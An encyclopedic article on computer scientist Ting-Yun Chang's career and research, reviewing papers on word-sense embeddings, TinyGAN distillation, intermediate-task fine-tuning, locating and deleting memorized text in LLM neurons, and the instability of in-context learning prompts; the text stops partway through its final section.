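# Ting-Yun Chang: career and research on language models

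## Career and early papers, from Taiwan to USC

Ting-Yun (Charlotte) Chang is a computer scientist who studies large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chang trained in Taiwan, then did doctoral research at the University of Southern California (USC) under Robin Jia and Jesse Thomason. Most of the USC papers trace a model's behaviour to its source, either inside the network or in the input text. A 2024 paper tests whether methods for locating memorized text inside a model work. Two others, from 2023 and 2024, study the unstable results of prompts that contain worked examples, and one from 2025 studies the inputs on which compressed models fail. Chang's earlier papers cover a wider range of topics, from dictionary definitions to pictures of animals.

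### Education and posts

Chang studied computer science at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan from 2014 to 2018, graduating second in a class of 41, and spent the autumn of 2015 as an exchange student at Tsinghua University in China. The earliest publication on Chang's 2024 CV is a 2016 demonstration of a program that solved mathematical word problems in English and explained its solutions. Chang then completed a master's degree at National Taiwan University from 2018 to 2020. Yun-Nung (Vivian) Chen advised the research, which was mainly on how models represent the meanings of words, with a smaller project on diagnosis from clinical notes. From 2020 to 2021, Chang was a research assistant to Chi-Jen Lu at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy.

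Chang began a doctorate at USC in 2021. Jia, an assistant professor there, says his research aims to understand deep learning systems for language and make sure they are reliable, and the papers he and Chang have written together fit that description. Chang also interned at Amazon Alexa AI in spring 2020, Amazon AWS AI in summer 2024, Google DeepMind in summer 2025 and Nvidia in spring 2026.

In March 2026, Chang's homepage still listed Chang as a "final-semester PhD student", with a USC research assistantship running to that spring. No later position is known. Chang's research interest at the time was making models more efficient to run through quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits) and compressing the memory a model keeps of the text so far.

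### Matching words to dictionary definitions (2019)

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Older methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed embedding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of *bank*, whose single embedding blends two meanings, the place that holds money and the side of a river. ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, use contextual embeddings, which are computed each time a word appears from the sentence around it.

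Chang and Chen (2019), in *What Does This Word Mean?*, asked how much of a word's sense its vector holds. They reasoned that if the sense is there, a network should be able to map the vector to the right dictionary definition. Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *xSense*, had already trained a network to write definitions word by word and released a large set of example sentences and definitions from the online Oxford dictionary. Chang and Chen reused this data but had their network choose a definition instead of writing one, which avoided the difficulty of generating and grading fluent text.

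The input *x* for each example consists of a fixed vector that identifies the target word and a vector from ELMo or BERT that depends on the sentence. A separate sentence encoder turns every definition in the dictionary into a vector. Chang and Chen trained a seven-layer network *f* to map each input as close as possible to the vector of its correct definition. They did not update BERT's weights, because they wanted to see what its embeddings already contained. At test time, the answer is the definition whose vector is nearest to *f(x)*. The candidates are all 79,030 definitions in the dictionary, including those of other words, so a random guess would be right less than 0.0013% of the time.

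In the first test, the sentences were new, but the words and definitions had appeared in training. The fixed word vector alone ranked the correct definition first 33.3% of the time. A vector for the whole sentence raised this to 59.4%, ELMo to 67.0%, and the smaller of two BERT models to 74.8%. According to Chang and Chen, ELMo and BERT did better than whole-sentence vectors because two sentences can use a word in the same sense while sharing few other words. The sentence vectors are then far apart, while the contextual vectors for the word may stay close.

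The results were far weaker for 1,000 words held out of training. The larger BERT model ranked the correct definition first in 3.5% of cases, against 1.8% for the fixed vector alone, and in the top ten in 15.6%. Some of the errors were reasonable, such as choosing "arrange something carefully into a particular shape or position" for *draw* in a sentence about curtains, which counted as wrong because the dictionary has an entry about pulling curtains. Still, the low scores suggest that the mapping learned more about particular words than about reading senses from vectors in general. Scores also fell sharply when Chang and Chen removed the fixed word vector and kept only the contextual one, which supports the same conclusion, though on familiar words they stayed about 7 points above the fixed vector alone.

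They also tried the mapping on Word-in-Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. They counted the senses as the same if the ten nearest definitions for each sentence had at least one entry in common. This method was right 68.6% of the time, versus 58.6% for the best earlier system in their comparison. The earlier systems mostly gave each sense of a word its own fixed vector, so much of the improvement probably came from BERT rather than the mapping.

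### TinyGAN (2020)

The first paper with Lu is about images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two competing networks. A generator makes pictures from random numbers, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. GANs are notoriously hard to train because the generator has no correct answer to copy and the discriminator's standard keeps changing. BigGAN, a GAN for the 1,000 object classes in the ImageNet picture collection, reduced the problem by being very large, but it needs too much memory and computation for small devices.

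In *TinyGAN*, Chang and Lu (2020) wanted to build a small image generator without the unstable training of a GAN. A new GAN has no target picture for each input, but a trained BigGAN can supply one. They gave BigGAN 3,000 random inputs for each class, saved the pictures, and trained a small "student" network to produce the same picture from the same input. This method, called black-box knowledge distillation, uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so they didn't need access to BigGAN's weights. They could also remove BigGAN from memory once they had saved the pictures.

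Matching the pictures pixel by pixel gave blurry results, so Chang and Lu added a small discriminator that learns to tell the student's pictures from BigGAN's, and trained the student to fool it. They also penalized differences between the two pictures in the discriminator's internal features, and used real ImageNet photographs as a further target. Pixel matching matters early in training, when the discriminator is still too weak to guide the student, and its weight shrinks to zero as training proceeds.

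The table gives their results on the 398 animal classes of ImageNet. The Inception Score measures how clearly an image classifier recognizes the pictures and how much they vary across classes (higher is better). The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the generated pictures are from real ones as a group (lower is better). SNGAN-projection is an older, mid-sized GAN.

| Generator | Parameters | Inception Score | FID |
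|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (the teacher) | 50.4 million | 146.1 | 19.8 |
| SNGAN-projection | 42.0 million | 31.4 | 29.0 |
| TinyGAN, standard layers | 9.3 million | 94.0 | 21.6 |
| TinyGAN, slimmed layers | 3.1 million | 79.2 | 24.2 |

The smallest version has a sixteenth of BigGAN's parameters and needs about a twentieth of the computation. Training took about three days on a single consumer graphics card and never collapsed, whereas training the same network without a teacher often did. The extra training terms were essential, since FID was 107.9 with pixel matching alone.

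Chang and Lu call the quality "competitive", which is generous because TinyGAN's Inception Score is little more than half of BigGAN's. The restriction to animals is a larger limitation. When they trained TinyGAN on all 1,000 classes at once, it produced blurred and unrealistic patches. They left that problem for later and suggested a separate small model for each group of similar classes. The comparison with SNGAN-projection somewhat favors TinyGAN, since SNGAN-projection has to cover every class. TinyGAN also inherits weaknesses from BigGAN, its teacher model, and tended to draw the same classes badly.

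### What an intermediate task teaches (2020–2022)

Chang returned to language research during the Alexa internship, working on Social IQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. In *Incorporating Commonsense Knowledge Graph in Pretrained Models for Social Commonsense Tasks* (2020), Chang, Liu and colleagues supplied the language model RoBERTa with facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, and raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 79.2%. The paper won the best-paper award at its workshop. In a companion paper, *Go Beyond Plain Fine-Tuning*, they reached 79.3% by training RoBERTa on other commonsense datasets before Social IQA.

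Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on labelled examples of one task. Intermediate-task training adds training on another task before that step, which often improves results. To investigate why, *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020), by Yada Pruksachatkun and colleagues, tested 110 pairs of intermediate and target tasks on RoBERTa. The most useful intermediate tasks tended to be ones that require complex reasoning, such as HellaSwag, but the evidence on which specific skills carried over was too diffuse for a firm conclusion.

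Each HellaSwag question gives the start of a scene and four possible next steps, one of which is right. In one example, a man washes shampoo out of his hair, and in the correct continuation he combs and dries it. A language model wrote all the wrong options, so a network could do well by recognizing machine-written text, without understanding the scene.

Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, built two intermediate tasks to separate these possibilities. For one, they deleted the start of every HellaSwag scene, leaving only the four possible endings. For the other, they cut Wikipedia sentences in half and used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write three false second halves for each. Neither task requires much common sense. They then tested RoBERTa-large on target tasks that included medical inference, word senses and social commonsense. They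 ran each pair of tasks 36 times, varying the learning rate, batch size, warm-up period and random seed. Repetition matters because fine-tuning sometimes fails and leaves a model near chance accuracy. An intermediate task can help by raising the best score or by making such failures rarer, and one run is not enough to tell which.

Both stripped-down tasks did about as well as HellaSwag across the targets. Chang and Lu also tested what RoBERTa had learned from HellaSwag itself. After normal training, it answered 84.8% of the questions correctly. When they hid the start of each scene, it still answered 65.0% correctly, compared with 25% by chance. The same model, without further training, picked the genuine half of a Wikipedia sentence 75.3% of the time. Much of its skill at HellaSwag was therefore skill at spotting machine text, so HellaSwag's benefits for other tasks are weak evidence that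 it teaches reasoning.

Some intermediate tasks that involved telling true from false made results worse. Chang and Lu tried a grammar test and a version of HellaSwag with the words of the false endings shuffled. Each lowered the average score on a mid-sized version of WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, by more than 1.5 points and the best score by at least 3.5. The benefit of an intermediate task also depended on the number of training examples for the target task. With 160 examples, RoBERTa learned almost nothing on its own, and an intermediate task helped a great deal. With more examples, the gain in the best score shrank, but the average stayed higher because fewer runs failed. As few as 2,000 examples of the intermediate task had a noticeable effect, which is evidence against the idea that the model was acquiring new knowledge of the world.

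Chang and Lu do not establish what the model does learn from the intermediate task. They guess that RoBERTa already has most of the knowledge the target tasks require, and that the intermediate task gets it used to choosing between options, which its original training of filling in missing words did not involve. As some support, they report that the two simple tasks raised accuracy on Social IQA from 35.0% to 43.2% and 44.0% before any training on Social IQA itself. But they call the idea "just an unverified hypothesis", and they concede that telling real text from fake could be described as a kind of reasoning. They also tested only one model. Their negative result is more solid, and it shows that an intermediate task can be widely useful without teaching the skill its name suggests.

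Chang's first paper at USC was again about carrying knowledge from one task to another. *CLiMB* (Srinivasan, Chang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark in which a model learns four image-and-text tasks in sequence, then adapts to new tasks from limited data. Existing methods could reduce the forgetting of old tasks, but none made earlier learning a notable help with later tasks, and most made it a hindrance.

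### The parts of a transformer

The later papers examine the model's internal parts. BERT, RoBERTa and nearly all LLMs are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers of the same design. The RoBERTa-large model that Chang and Lu used has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, and represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers.

A transformer splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. This vector begins the residual stream, a running sum that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. Each token position has its own stream, which runs from the first layer to the last.

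Each layer starts with its attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights, adding up to 1, over the positions it can draw on. It uses these weights to mix information from those positions into one vector, which it adds to the stream. In "The trophy does not fit in the case because it is too big", a head might carry information about the trophy to the position of "it". In a model that predicts the next token, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones.

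The feed-forward network (FFN, also called an MLP) comes next and processes each position separately. It expands the vector *x* from the stream into a hidden vector, usually about four times as long, and then shrinks it back to the original size. Each entry of the hidden vector is a neuron. In the simplest design, neuron *i* compares *x* with a pattern *kᵢ* learned during training. Its activation is *aᵢ = g(kᵢ · x)*, where *g* is a simple function that, for instance, turns negative values into zero. Each neuron also has its own output vector *vᵢ*, which is multiplied by *aᵢ*, so a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing. The FFN adds the sum of these contributions to the stream.

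Researchers often treat a single attention head or FFN as a unit, called a component. RoBERTa-large has 384 heads and 24 FFNs, for a total of 408 components.

After the last layer, an LLM compares the final vector at a position with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from some rescaling. A researcher can calculate how much a single attention head added to a token's logit, or set one neuron to zero and measure how the model's output changes.

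## Testing whether memorized text can be located in a model

LLMs can reproduce parts of their training text almost word for word, which is a problem when that text is private or copyrighted. GPT-2, for example, can output private contact details from its training data. Retraining a model without the offending text costs too much, so researchers look for ways to remove it from the finished model, which they call unlearning. One idea is to find the neurons responsible for the text and disable them. This depends on localization, which means identifying the parts of a model responsible for a given behaviour. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested whether localization methods work.

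Researchers had usually checked a location by editing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changed as intended. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues showed that this check is unreliable. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. To locate each fact by Causal Tracing, they garbled the subject's name, then restored the model's original internal state a few layers at a time to see where the right answer came back. They then used the editing method ROME to overwrite each fact with a false one by changing a single FFN.

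Edits were generally no more successful at the layers tracing identified, although they should have been if tracing had found the right place. The correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13 at the layer ROME normally changes, and near zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. An edit can therefore override a fact from many layers, so its success is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

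### Planting a sentence and deleting one

Chang and colleagues built two tests that don't rely on editing. Both concern memorized sequences, which are training texts that the model continues almost word for word when given their opening. They distinguish memorizing a sequence from knowing a fact, which a model can express in many wordings.

The injection test, INJ, creates a memory whose location is known in advance. The data are 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and the models' training data is older than that. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model and picked 1% or 0.1% of the FFN output vectors (*vᵢ*) at random. They trained only those vectors until the model had learned the sentence, and froze everything else. Each vector belongs to one neuron, so they knew which neurons a good method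 should find. The score is recall:

*recall = injected neurons the method picks ÷ all injected neurons*

A method picks a fixed share of the neurons in every layer. A random 0.5% would include 0.5% of the injected neurons on average.

The deletion test, DEL, uses text that a model memorized in its original training and whose true location in the model is unknown. Chang and colleagues collected 505 such sequences for each of two Pythia models, which belong to an open family with public training data, and 105 for GPT2-XL. Each Pythia sequence has a 32-token opening and a 48-token continuation, and the model had to predict at least 90% of the continuation correctly. For one target sequence at a time, they zeroed the activations of the neurons that a method had picked. They then measured accuracy on the target, accuracy on the other memorized sequences, and perplexity on 2,048 random texts. Perplexity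 measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise indicates damage to its general ability. A good method greatly lowers accuracy on the target and barely changes the other two measures.

The researchers chose to switch neurons off because it is a crude intervention. Retraining weights allows so much freedom that it can delete a text even when applied in the wrong place, whereas switching off a few neurons should delete the text only if those neurons matter for recalling it.

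A later experiment supports their caution about editing, though it tested truthfulness rather than memorized text. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), from the ICLR conference's blog track, examines a published claim that 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B control whether it answers truthfully. With the original, fairly crude edit, those 16 heads worked much better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but editing 16 random heads often did equally well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own. In DEL, by contrast, switching off random neurons has almost no effect, so the test does separate the chosen neurons from arbitrary ones. But it shows only that the model needs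 those neurons to recite the text, not that the text is stored there.

### Five ways to choose neurons

Each of the five methods scores every neuron by its importance to one sequence *x* and selects the highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Several use the memorization loss *ℓ(x)*, the average of −log *P* over the continuation, where *P* is the probability the model assigns to each correct token. A well-memorized sequence has a loss close to zero.

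Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and records how much *ℓ(x)* rises. Activations scores a neuron by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, |*aᵢ*| · ‖*vᵢ*‖, averaged over the continuation. Integrated Gradients scales a layer's hidden vector *a* from zero up to its actual value and adds up how strongly the probability of the correct token responds to neuron *i* along the way:

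*score = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αa)/∂aᵢ dα*

The other two come from pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by removing parts it can do without. In Slimming, every neuron's activation is multiplied by a mask value *mᵢ* between 0 and 1. All the mask values start at 1, and training adjusts them together while the model's own weights stay frozen:

*minimize over m: ℓ(x; m) + λ Σ |mᵢ|*

Here *ℓ(x; m)* is the memorization loss with the mask applied, and the sum runs over the neurons in all layers. The first term rises when the mask suppresses neurons needed to reproduce the text. The second penalizes every neuron that stays on, and *λ* balances the two. The mask values of unneeded neurons move towards zero, and the final *mᵢ* is the neuron's score.

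Slimming tends to leave many mask values between 0 and 1, but in the deletion test a neuron is either on or off. Hard Concrete fixes this mismatch by drawing each mask value at random from a distribution that favours 0 and 1, and learning the parameters of that distribution.

The methods' running times vary widely. For one sequence on Pythia-6.9B, Activations takes about 0.3 seconds, Slimming 12 seconds, Hard Concrete a minute, Integrated Gradients 43 minutes, and Zero-Out eight and a half hours. Chang and colleagues therefore have no Zero-Out results for that model.

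### Erasing a text and sparing the others

The table gives the Pythia-6.9B results when each method picks 0.5% of neurons. The INJ column is for the 0.1% injection. The ratio is the accuracy lost on the target divided by the accuracy lost on other memorized sequences, so a higher ratio means a more specific deletion.

| Method | INJ: recall | DEL: points lost on target | DEL: points lost on others | Ratio | DEL: rise in perplexity |
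|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 | 14.7 | 3.9 | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7 | 11.3 | 4.3 | 0.58 |
| Activations | 59.5% | 26.8 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 0.37 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 1 | 0.02 |

All four methods do far better than chance on both tests, but Hard Concrete's 82.3% recall comes with many false positives. Pythia-6.9B has 524,288 FFN neurons, so a 0.1% injection uses about 524 of them. Hard Concrete picks about 2,620 neurons and finds roughly 431 of the 524, so about 2,190 of its picks are wrong. When it may pick only as many neurons as were injected, its recall falls to 46.4%.

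In DEL, Hard Concrete erases the most. The deletion lowers the model's accuracy on the target's tokens from 99.7% to about 42%, and some of the tokens it still predicts correctly are probably ones that any good language model could guess. But the deletion also lowers accuracy on other memorized sequences by an average of 14.7 points across about 500 texts. Integrated Gradients does less damage elsewhere but erases much less of the target.

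Chang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the methods, but it depends partly on how many neurons are switched off. On Pythia-6.9B, Integrated Gradients looks more selective partly because it erases less. With only 0.1% of that model's neurons off, Hard Concrete lowers the score for the target text by 29.2 points and for the other texts by 3.8, a ratio of 7.7. That is close to Integrated Gradients' result with five times as many neurons off. On GPT2-XL, with 0.5% off, the two methods have nearly identical ratios of about 12, and Hard Concrete erases more (57.1 points against 40.8). The comparison between models is loose because the GPT2-XL texts are a smaller set that the team chose by hand.

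### Whether the two tests agree

The paper's abstract reports that the two tests "yield consistent rankings of five localization methods". Hard Concrete ranks slightly ahead of Slimming, followed by Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients, with Activations last. For DEL, this ranking counts only the damage to the target sequence, because INJ has no equivalent of the other memorized sequences. Integrated Gradients would rank higher if sparing those sequences also counted.

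Even on those terms, the lower half of the ranking doesn't hold everywhere. In INJ at the 0.1% ratio, Activations beats Integrated Gradients on both Pythia models, whichever share of neurons the methods pick. It scores 59.5% against 39.6% on the 6.9B model and 52.5% against 30.2% on the 2.8B model. At the 1% ratio, Integrated Gradients leads when the methods pick few neurons, and on the 6.9B model the two tie at about 27% when they pick 5%. Activations may do well in INJ because INJ changes the vectors *vᵢ*, whose length is part of the Activations score. Training that lengthens a vector would raise its neuron's score directly, which would make the method's good result partly a product of the test.

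The evidence for the two pruning methods' lead is much stronger. Chang and colleagues compared each of them with Integrated Gradients in 24 INJ settings and 6 DEL settings, and 58 of the 60 differences were statistically significant. They ran no such test between Integrated Gradients and Activations. They suggest that the pruning methods do better because they choose many neurons jointly, while the other methods consider each neuron on its own. Zero-Out's poor performance fits this explanation, since it measures the exact effect of removing one neuron, which turned out to be a poor guide to the effect of removing hundreds together.

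A different way of scoring can also change which method ranks first. In *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) reused the five methods and the memorized Pythia sequences, but scored each edited model on how many of the sequences it could still reproduce. Pythia-6.9B reproduced 89.3% of them before any deletion. Slimming cut this to 58.0%, Hard Concrete to 13.7% and Activations to 7.1%. Activations also raised perplexity less than Hard Concrete did, from 19.5 to 25.5 rather than 27.0. The best method for deleting a whole collection of texts may not be the best for deleting one and keeping the rest. Deleting the whole collection is easier, because the neurons that many memorized texts share are then the right ones to remove.

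### Do related texts share neurons?

Chang and colleagues checked which other memorized texts were damaged when they deleted one. In GPT2-XL, removing one postal address with Hard Concrete also damaged other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another, and the neurons for the order of the zodiac signs were also needed for the order of the planets. With the other methods, interference occurred within similar groups of texts.

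The methods may confuse related memorized texts because they are too coarse to separate them, or because the model uses the same neurons for them, in which case perfect localization of a single text is impossible. Chang and colleagues leave the question open. They point out that some web pages collect famous quotations from many books, so a model may have learned those passages together. It is also debatable whether a method should be penalized for damaging a closely related text. Several methods confuse the same texts, which is some evidence that the model shares neurons between them, but all of these methods cover only FFN neurons and might have the same limitations.

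Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for shared parts in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They calculated how much each weight in the Pythia models had contributed, over the course of training, to learning 64 memorized sequences, then set the top contributors to zero. In Pythia-1B, removing about 0.002% of the weights stopped the model from reciting any of the sequences, with only a small effect on its predictions for ordinary text. In models of up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head did the same. Because these removals affected every sampled text, the removed parts can't be specific to any one of them. They seem instead to support recitation in general, and Eichin and colleagues describe a shared mechanism that forms early in training. They acknowledge that it is unclear how such a removal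 affects the model's other abilities.

Sakarvadia and colleagues cite the 2024 paper as evidence that memorized data can be localized, while Eichin and colleagues cite it as casting doubt on localization methods. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) write that the neurons identified in the 2024 paper are "largely shared across memorized sequences". This overstates the result, because on Pythia-6.9B the neurons selected by Hard Concrete had about four times as much effect on the target text as on the average other text.

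### Attention heads and other gaps in the tests

Chang and colleagues searched for memorized text only in FFNs, following earlier work that treated them as a model's memory, and they list this as a limitation of the paper. Other studies suggest that attention also plays an important role. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr and colleagues studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, and found one attention head in the lower layers that was strongly linked to memorized paragraphs. The review in *Guess or Recall?* (2025) covers both this study and work by Menta and colleagues, who reduced verbatim recall by switching off attention in the highest layers, with little loss of performance. The same review describes a study by Huang and colleagues in which certain tokens in the opening trigger parts of the continuation and the model's ordinary language skill fills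 in the rest, so the paragraph is not stored in any single place.

The results of Eichin and colleagues help explain why studies disagree about the location. The learning of memorized text was spread across the model but strongest in the FFNs and the lower layers, while most of the weights whose removal stopped the recitation were in attention. Studies can therefore get different answers depending on whether they look for where the model learned a text or which weights must be removed to stop the recitation. DEL addresses only the second question, and only for FFNs.

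The two papers agree that memorized text is spread across layers. Chang and colleagues found that concentrating a fixed number of deletions in one layer erased far less memorized text than spreading them over all the layers. The exception was the bottom layer, where deletions damaged every memorized text, so they left it out of DEL. They took this to mean that the bottom layer handles basic processing that all text needs.

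Chang and colleagues name two further limitations. First, DEL only sets activations to zero, and other ways of disabling a part, such as replacing its activation with an average value, might give different results. Eichin and colleagues found that replacing weights with group averages worked about as well as zeroing them, which is mildly reassuring, though they tested weights rather than neurons. Second, INJ counts every injected neuron as part of the memory even though the model may not need all of them, so a method may score lower for skipping neurons that do nothing. Chang and colleagues partly address this by noting that the smaller injection, where the model has less room to leave vectors unused, generally gave higher recall.

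Neurons may also be too coarse a unit. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that removing individual weights generally erased memorized text from Pythia models better than removing neurons. Their best method, BalancedSubnet, learns a mask much as Slimming does, but adds a penalty for removing weights that are important for other text. This directly addresses the problem DEL revealed, since none of the five methods takes other texts into account when choosing neurons. On Pythia-6.9B, BalancedSubnet left 6.5% of the sequences recoverable and raised perplexity only to 22.7.

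### Does finding the right weights help to remove a text?

The practical case for localization rests on the assumption that locating memorized text more accurately helps to remove it. Hase and colleagues found no such link for editing facts, and Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lee and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion for unlearning. But both studies had to rely on a localization method to identify where the knowledge was, so their results are weak evidence against the link if that method was wrong.

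Boglioni and colleagues got around this by extending the idea behind INJ. They credit INJ as a first step towards a known ground truth, but object that it trains the chosen weights on one sentence without any ordinary text, works with whole neurons, and was never used to judge unlearning. In their version, training on invented people's personal details could change only certain randomly chosen weights, while ordinary text mixed into the training updated the whole model. They then ran three leading unlearning methods and checked which weights each one changed. Their score is the chance that a weight holding the information ranks above one that doesn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

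For email addresses in a model with a billion parameters, the best of the three scored 0.515, even though it had nearly stopped the model from outputting the addresses. A simple method given the right weights to target scored 0.915. Boglioni and colleagues then briefly trained the models on other people's details to see whether the deleted ones would return. Models treated with the method that had the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses. Accurate location therefore made removal last longer in this test, although for phone and driver's licence numbers the best ordinary method was equally effective at preventing the details from returning.

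Hard Concrete and Slimming were not among the methods tested, so these poor scores don't overturn the INJ results. The scores show that a model can stop producing a text while the weights that hold it stay mostly unchanged. Boglioni and colleagues also accept that memories in an ordinary model may not be very localized. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorizes to chosen weights during training, so that it doesn't need to be located afterwards.

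## Why prompts give unstable results

An LLM can often do a new task when the prompt includes a few solved examples of it. This is called in-context learning. To classify film reviews, for example, a prompt might contain four reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth with no label. The model's answer is whichever label word it gives the higher probability. The model's weights don't change, so it can do many tasks without further training.

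A language model's results can depend heavily on details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines prompt sensitivity as how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of its prompt. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) gives an example from AGNews, a task of sorting news stories into world, sports, business and technology. One template (the fixed wording around each example) put a line break between the story and the question about its topic, and another put a space there. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, was right 39% of the time with the line break and 89% with the space. The gap persisted when accuracy was averaged over five different sets of examples, at 43.9% with the line break and 88.5% with the space.

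### Choosing better examples

People usually build a prompt by drawing a few examples at random from a training set. In *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, Chang and Jia (2023) kept the model and the template fixed and looked for a small subset of examples from which almost any random draw would work well.

For each task they took 1,000 training examples and built about 50,000 prompts, each with three or four examples drawn at random. They measured the model's accuracy with every prompt on a small development set, separate from the final test questions. They then scored the training examples by two methods. CondAcc gives each example the average accuracy of the prompts that contain it:

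*score(i) = average of Acc(Z) over all prompts Z that contain example i*

This ignores where in the prompt the example stood and how confident the model was. The other method, Datamodels, uses both. For each development question, it starts from the margin, which is the logit of the right label minus the highest logit of a wrong one. The margin is positive when the model answers correctly. A linear regression then predicts the margin from which example is in which position:

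*predicted margin = b + w(z₁, 1) + w(z₂, 2) + … + w(z_K, K)*

Here *z_j* is the example in position *j*, and *b* is a constant. A positive weight means that having the example in that position helps the model with the question. An example's score is its number of positive weights across all questions and positions.

With either method, Chang and Jia kept the 20 highest-scoring examples, with equal numbers for each label. They drew 50 random prompts from these examples and tested each prompt on 1,000 new questions. The five tasks were AGNews, the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), telling subjective sentences from objective ones (Subj), and classifying why a scientific paper cites another (SciCite). Across GPT-J and OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, CondAcc raised average accuracy by 7.7 points and Datamodels by 6.3, compared with drawing prompts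 from all 1,000 examples.

Stability improved on most tasks but not all. On SST-2 with GPT-J, CondAcc raised average accuracy from 77.8% to 86.7%, and the accuracy of the worst of the 50 prompts from 50.8% to 68.2%. On Subj, average accuracy rose by more than ten points, but the worst prompt stayed at chance and the spread between prompts grew, so the word "stabilize" in the title is too strong for that task.

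The chosen examples had surprisingly little in common. They were not unusually long or hard for the model to predict, but neither were most of the other examples. They were also no more diverse than random subsets, although other researchers had found diversity useful when picking new examples for each test question. Chang and Jia also tested a variant that didn't need labels for the training set, in which they paired each text with every possible label and used CondAcc to choose among the pairs. About half the examples chosen for BoolQ had the wrong label, and correcting those labels lowered GPT-J's average accuracy by 1.9 points.

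Chang and Jia think that good examples help the model identify the task. Their best evidence comes from prompts in which all four examples have the same label, which normally lead a model to repeat that label. On SST-2, GPT-J scored 51.7% with four random negative reviews and 72.8% with four negative reviews chosen by Datamodels. The chosen SST-2 examples also worked better than random ones on longer film reviews from another dataset.

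This does not give general rules for writing good examples, and which examples work well often depends on the model. On SST-2, the CondAcc scores for GPT-J and OPT-13B had a correlation of only 0.15. The search also needs results from at least 10,000 prompts, and the largest run took more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, so it makes most sense for a task that someone will run many times on the same model.

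### Grading each part of the model

The 2024 paper looks for the cause inside the model, where each component (an attention head or FFN) adds one term to the logits:

*logits = Σ gⱼ, where gⱼ = U · Cⱼ*

*Cⱼ* is the output of component *j* after the model's final rescaling, and *U* is the matrix that turns a vector into scores (logits) for every token. The rescaling depends on the size of the sum of all the components' outputs, so Chang and colleagues calculate it once from the full model and apply it to each component. The components' scores then add up exactly to the model's logits.

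Early decoding means applying *U* to an intermediate state to read a prediction from it. Here it gives each component its own prediction, the label with the highest score in *gⱼ*, so each component's accuracy can be measured. This accuracy reflects only what the component adds directly to the output, not how it may affect the answer by changing what later components do.

Chang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-Instruct-7B and Llama-3-8B on eight classification tasks, with 15 prompts for each. They describe three notable kinds of component:

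- Good components do well alone, sometimes better than the full model. The best one in Llama-2-7B beat the full model by 5.4 points on average.
- Bad components do much worse than chance. The worst one in Llama-2-7B averaged 24.5%, where guessing would give 41.7%.
- Label-biased components give the same answer to every question. They made up between 23% and 30% of components. The most biased ones kept giving their usual label even when every example in the prompt had the opposite one.

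A component that is usually wrong can still carry information. On SST-2, which has two labels, the worst component of Llama-2-7B was right 12.1% of the time, so reversing its answers would make it right 87.9% of the time. Three of the five worst attention heads on this task attended mostly to the correct label word in the prompt, then lowered that word's score. Chang and colleagues did not see this pattern on other tasks.

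They picked the best component using the test questions themselves, which inflates its score. The effect is probably small on SST-2, where the best component of an untrained Llama-2-7B reached only 55.2%, compared with 91.7% in the trained model. But on Llama-3-8B the best component's average lead was 0.7 points, which selection alone might explain. It is fairer to pick the component on one dataset and test it on another. The best SST-2 component in Llama-2-7B scored 94.9% on Yelp reviews, compared with 84.7% for the full model. For Llama-3-8B, the full model did better, scoring 97.8% to the component's 95.9%.

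### What stays the same when the prompt changes

In the AGNews example, the line break cut the full model's accuracy by half, but the components' accuracies under the two templates had a correlation of 0.81. Some components were right more than 70% of the time even with the bad template. The components therefore still had much of the ability to do the task, but the sum of their outputs did not reflect it.

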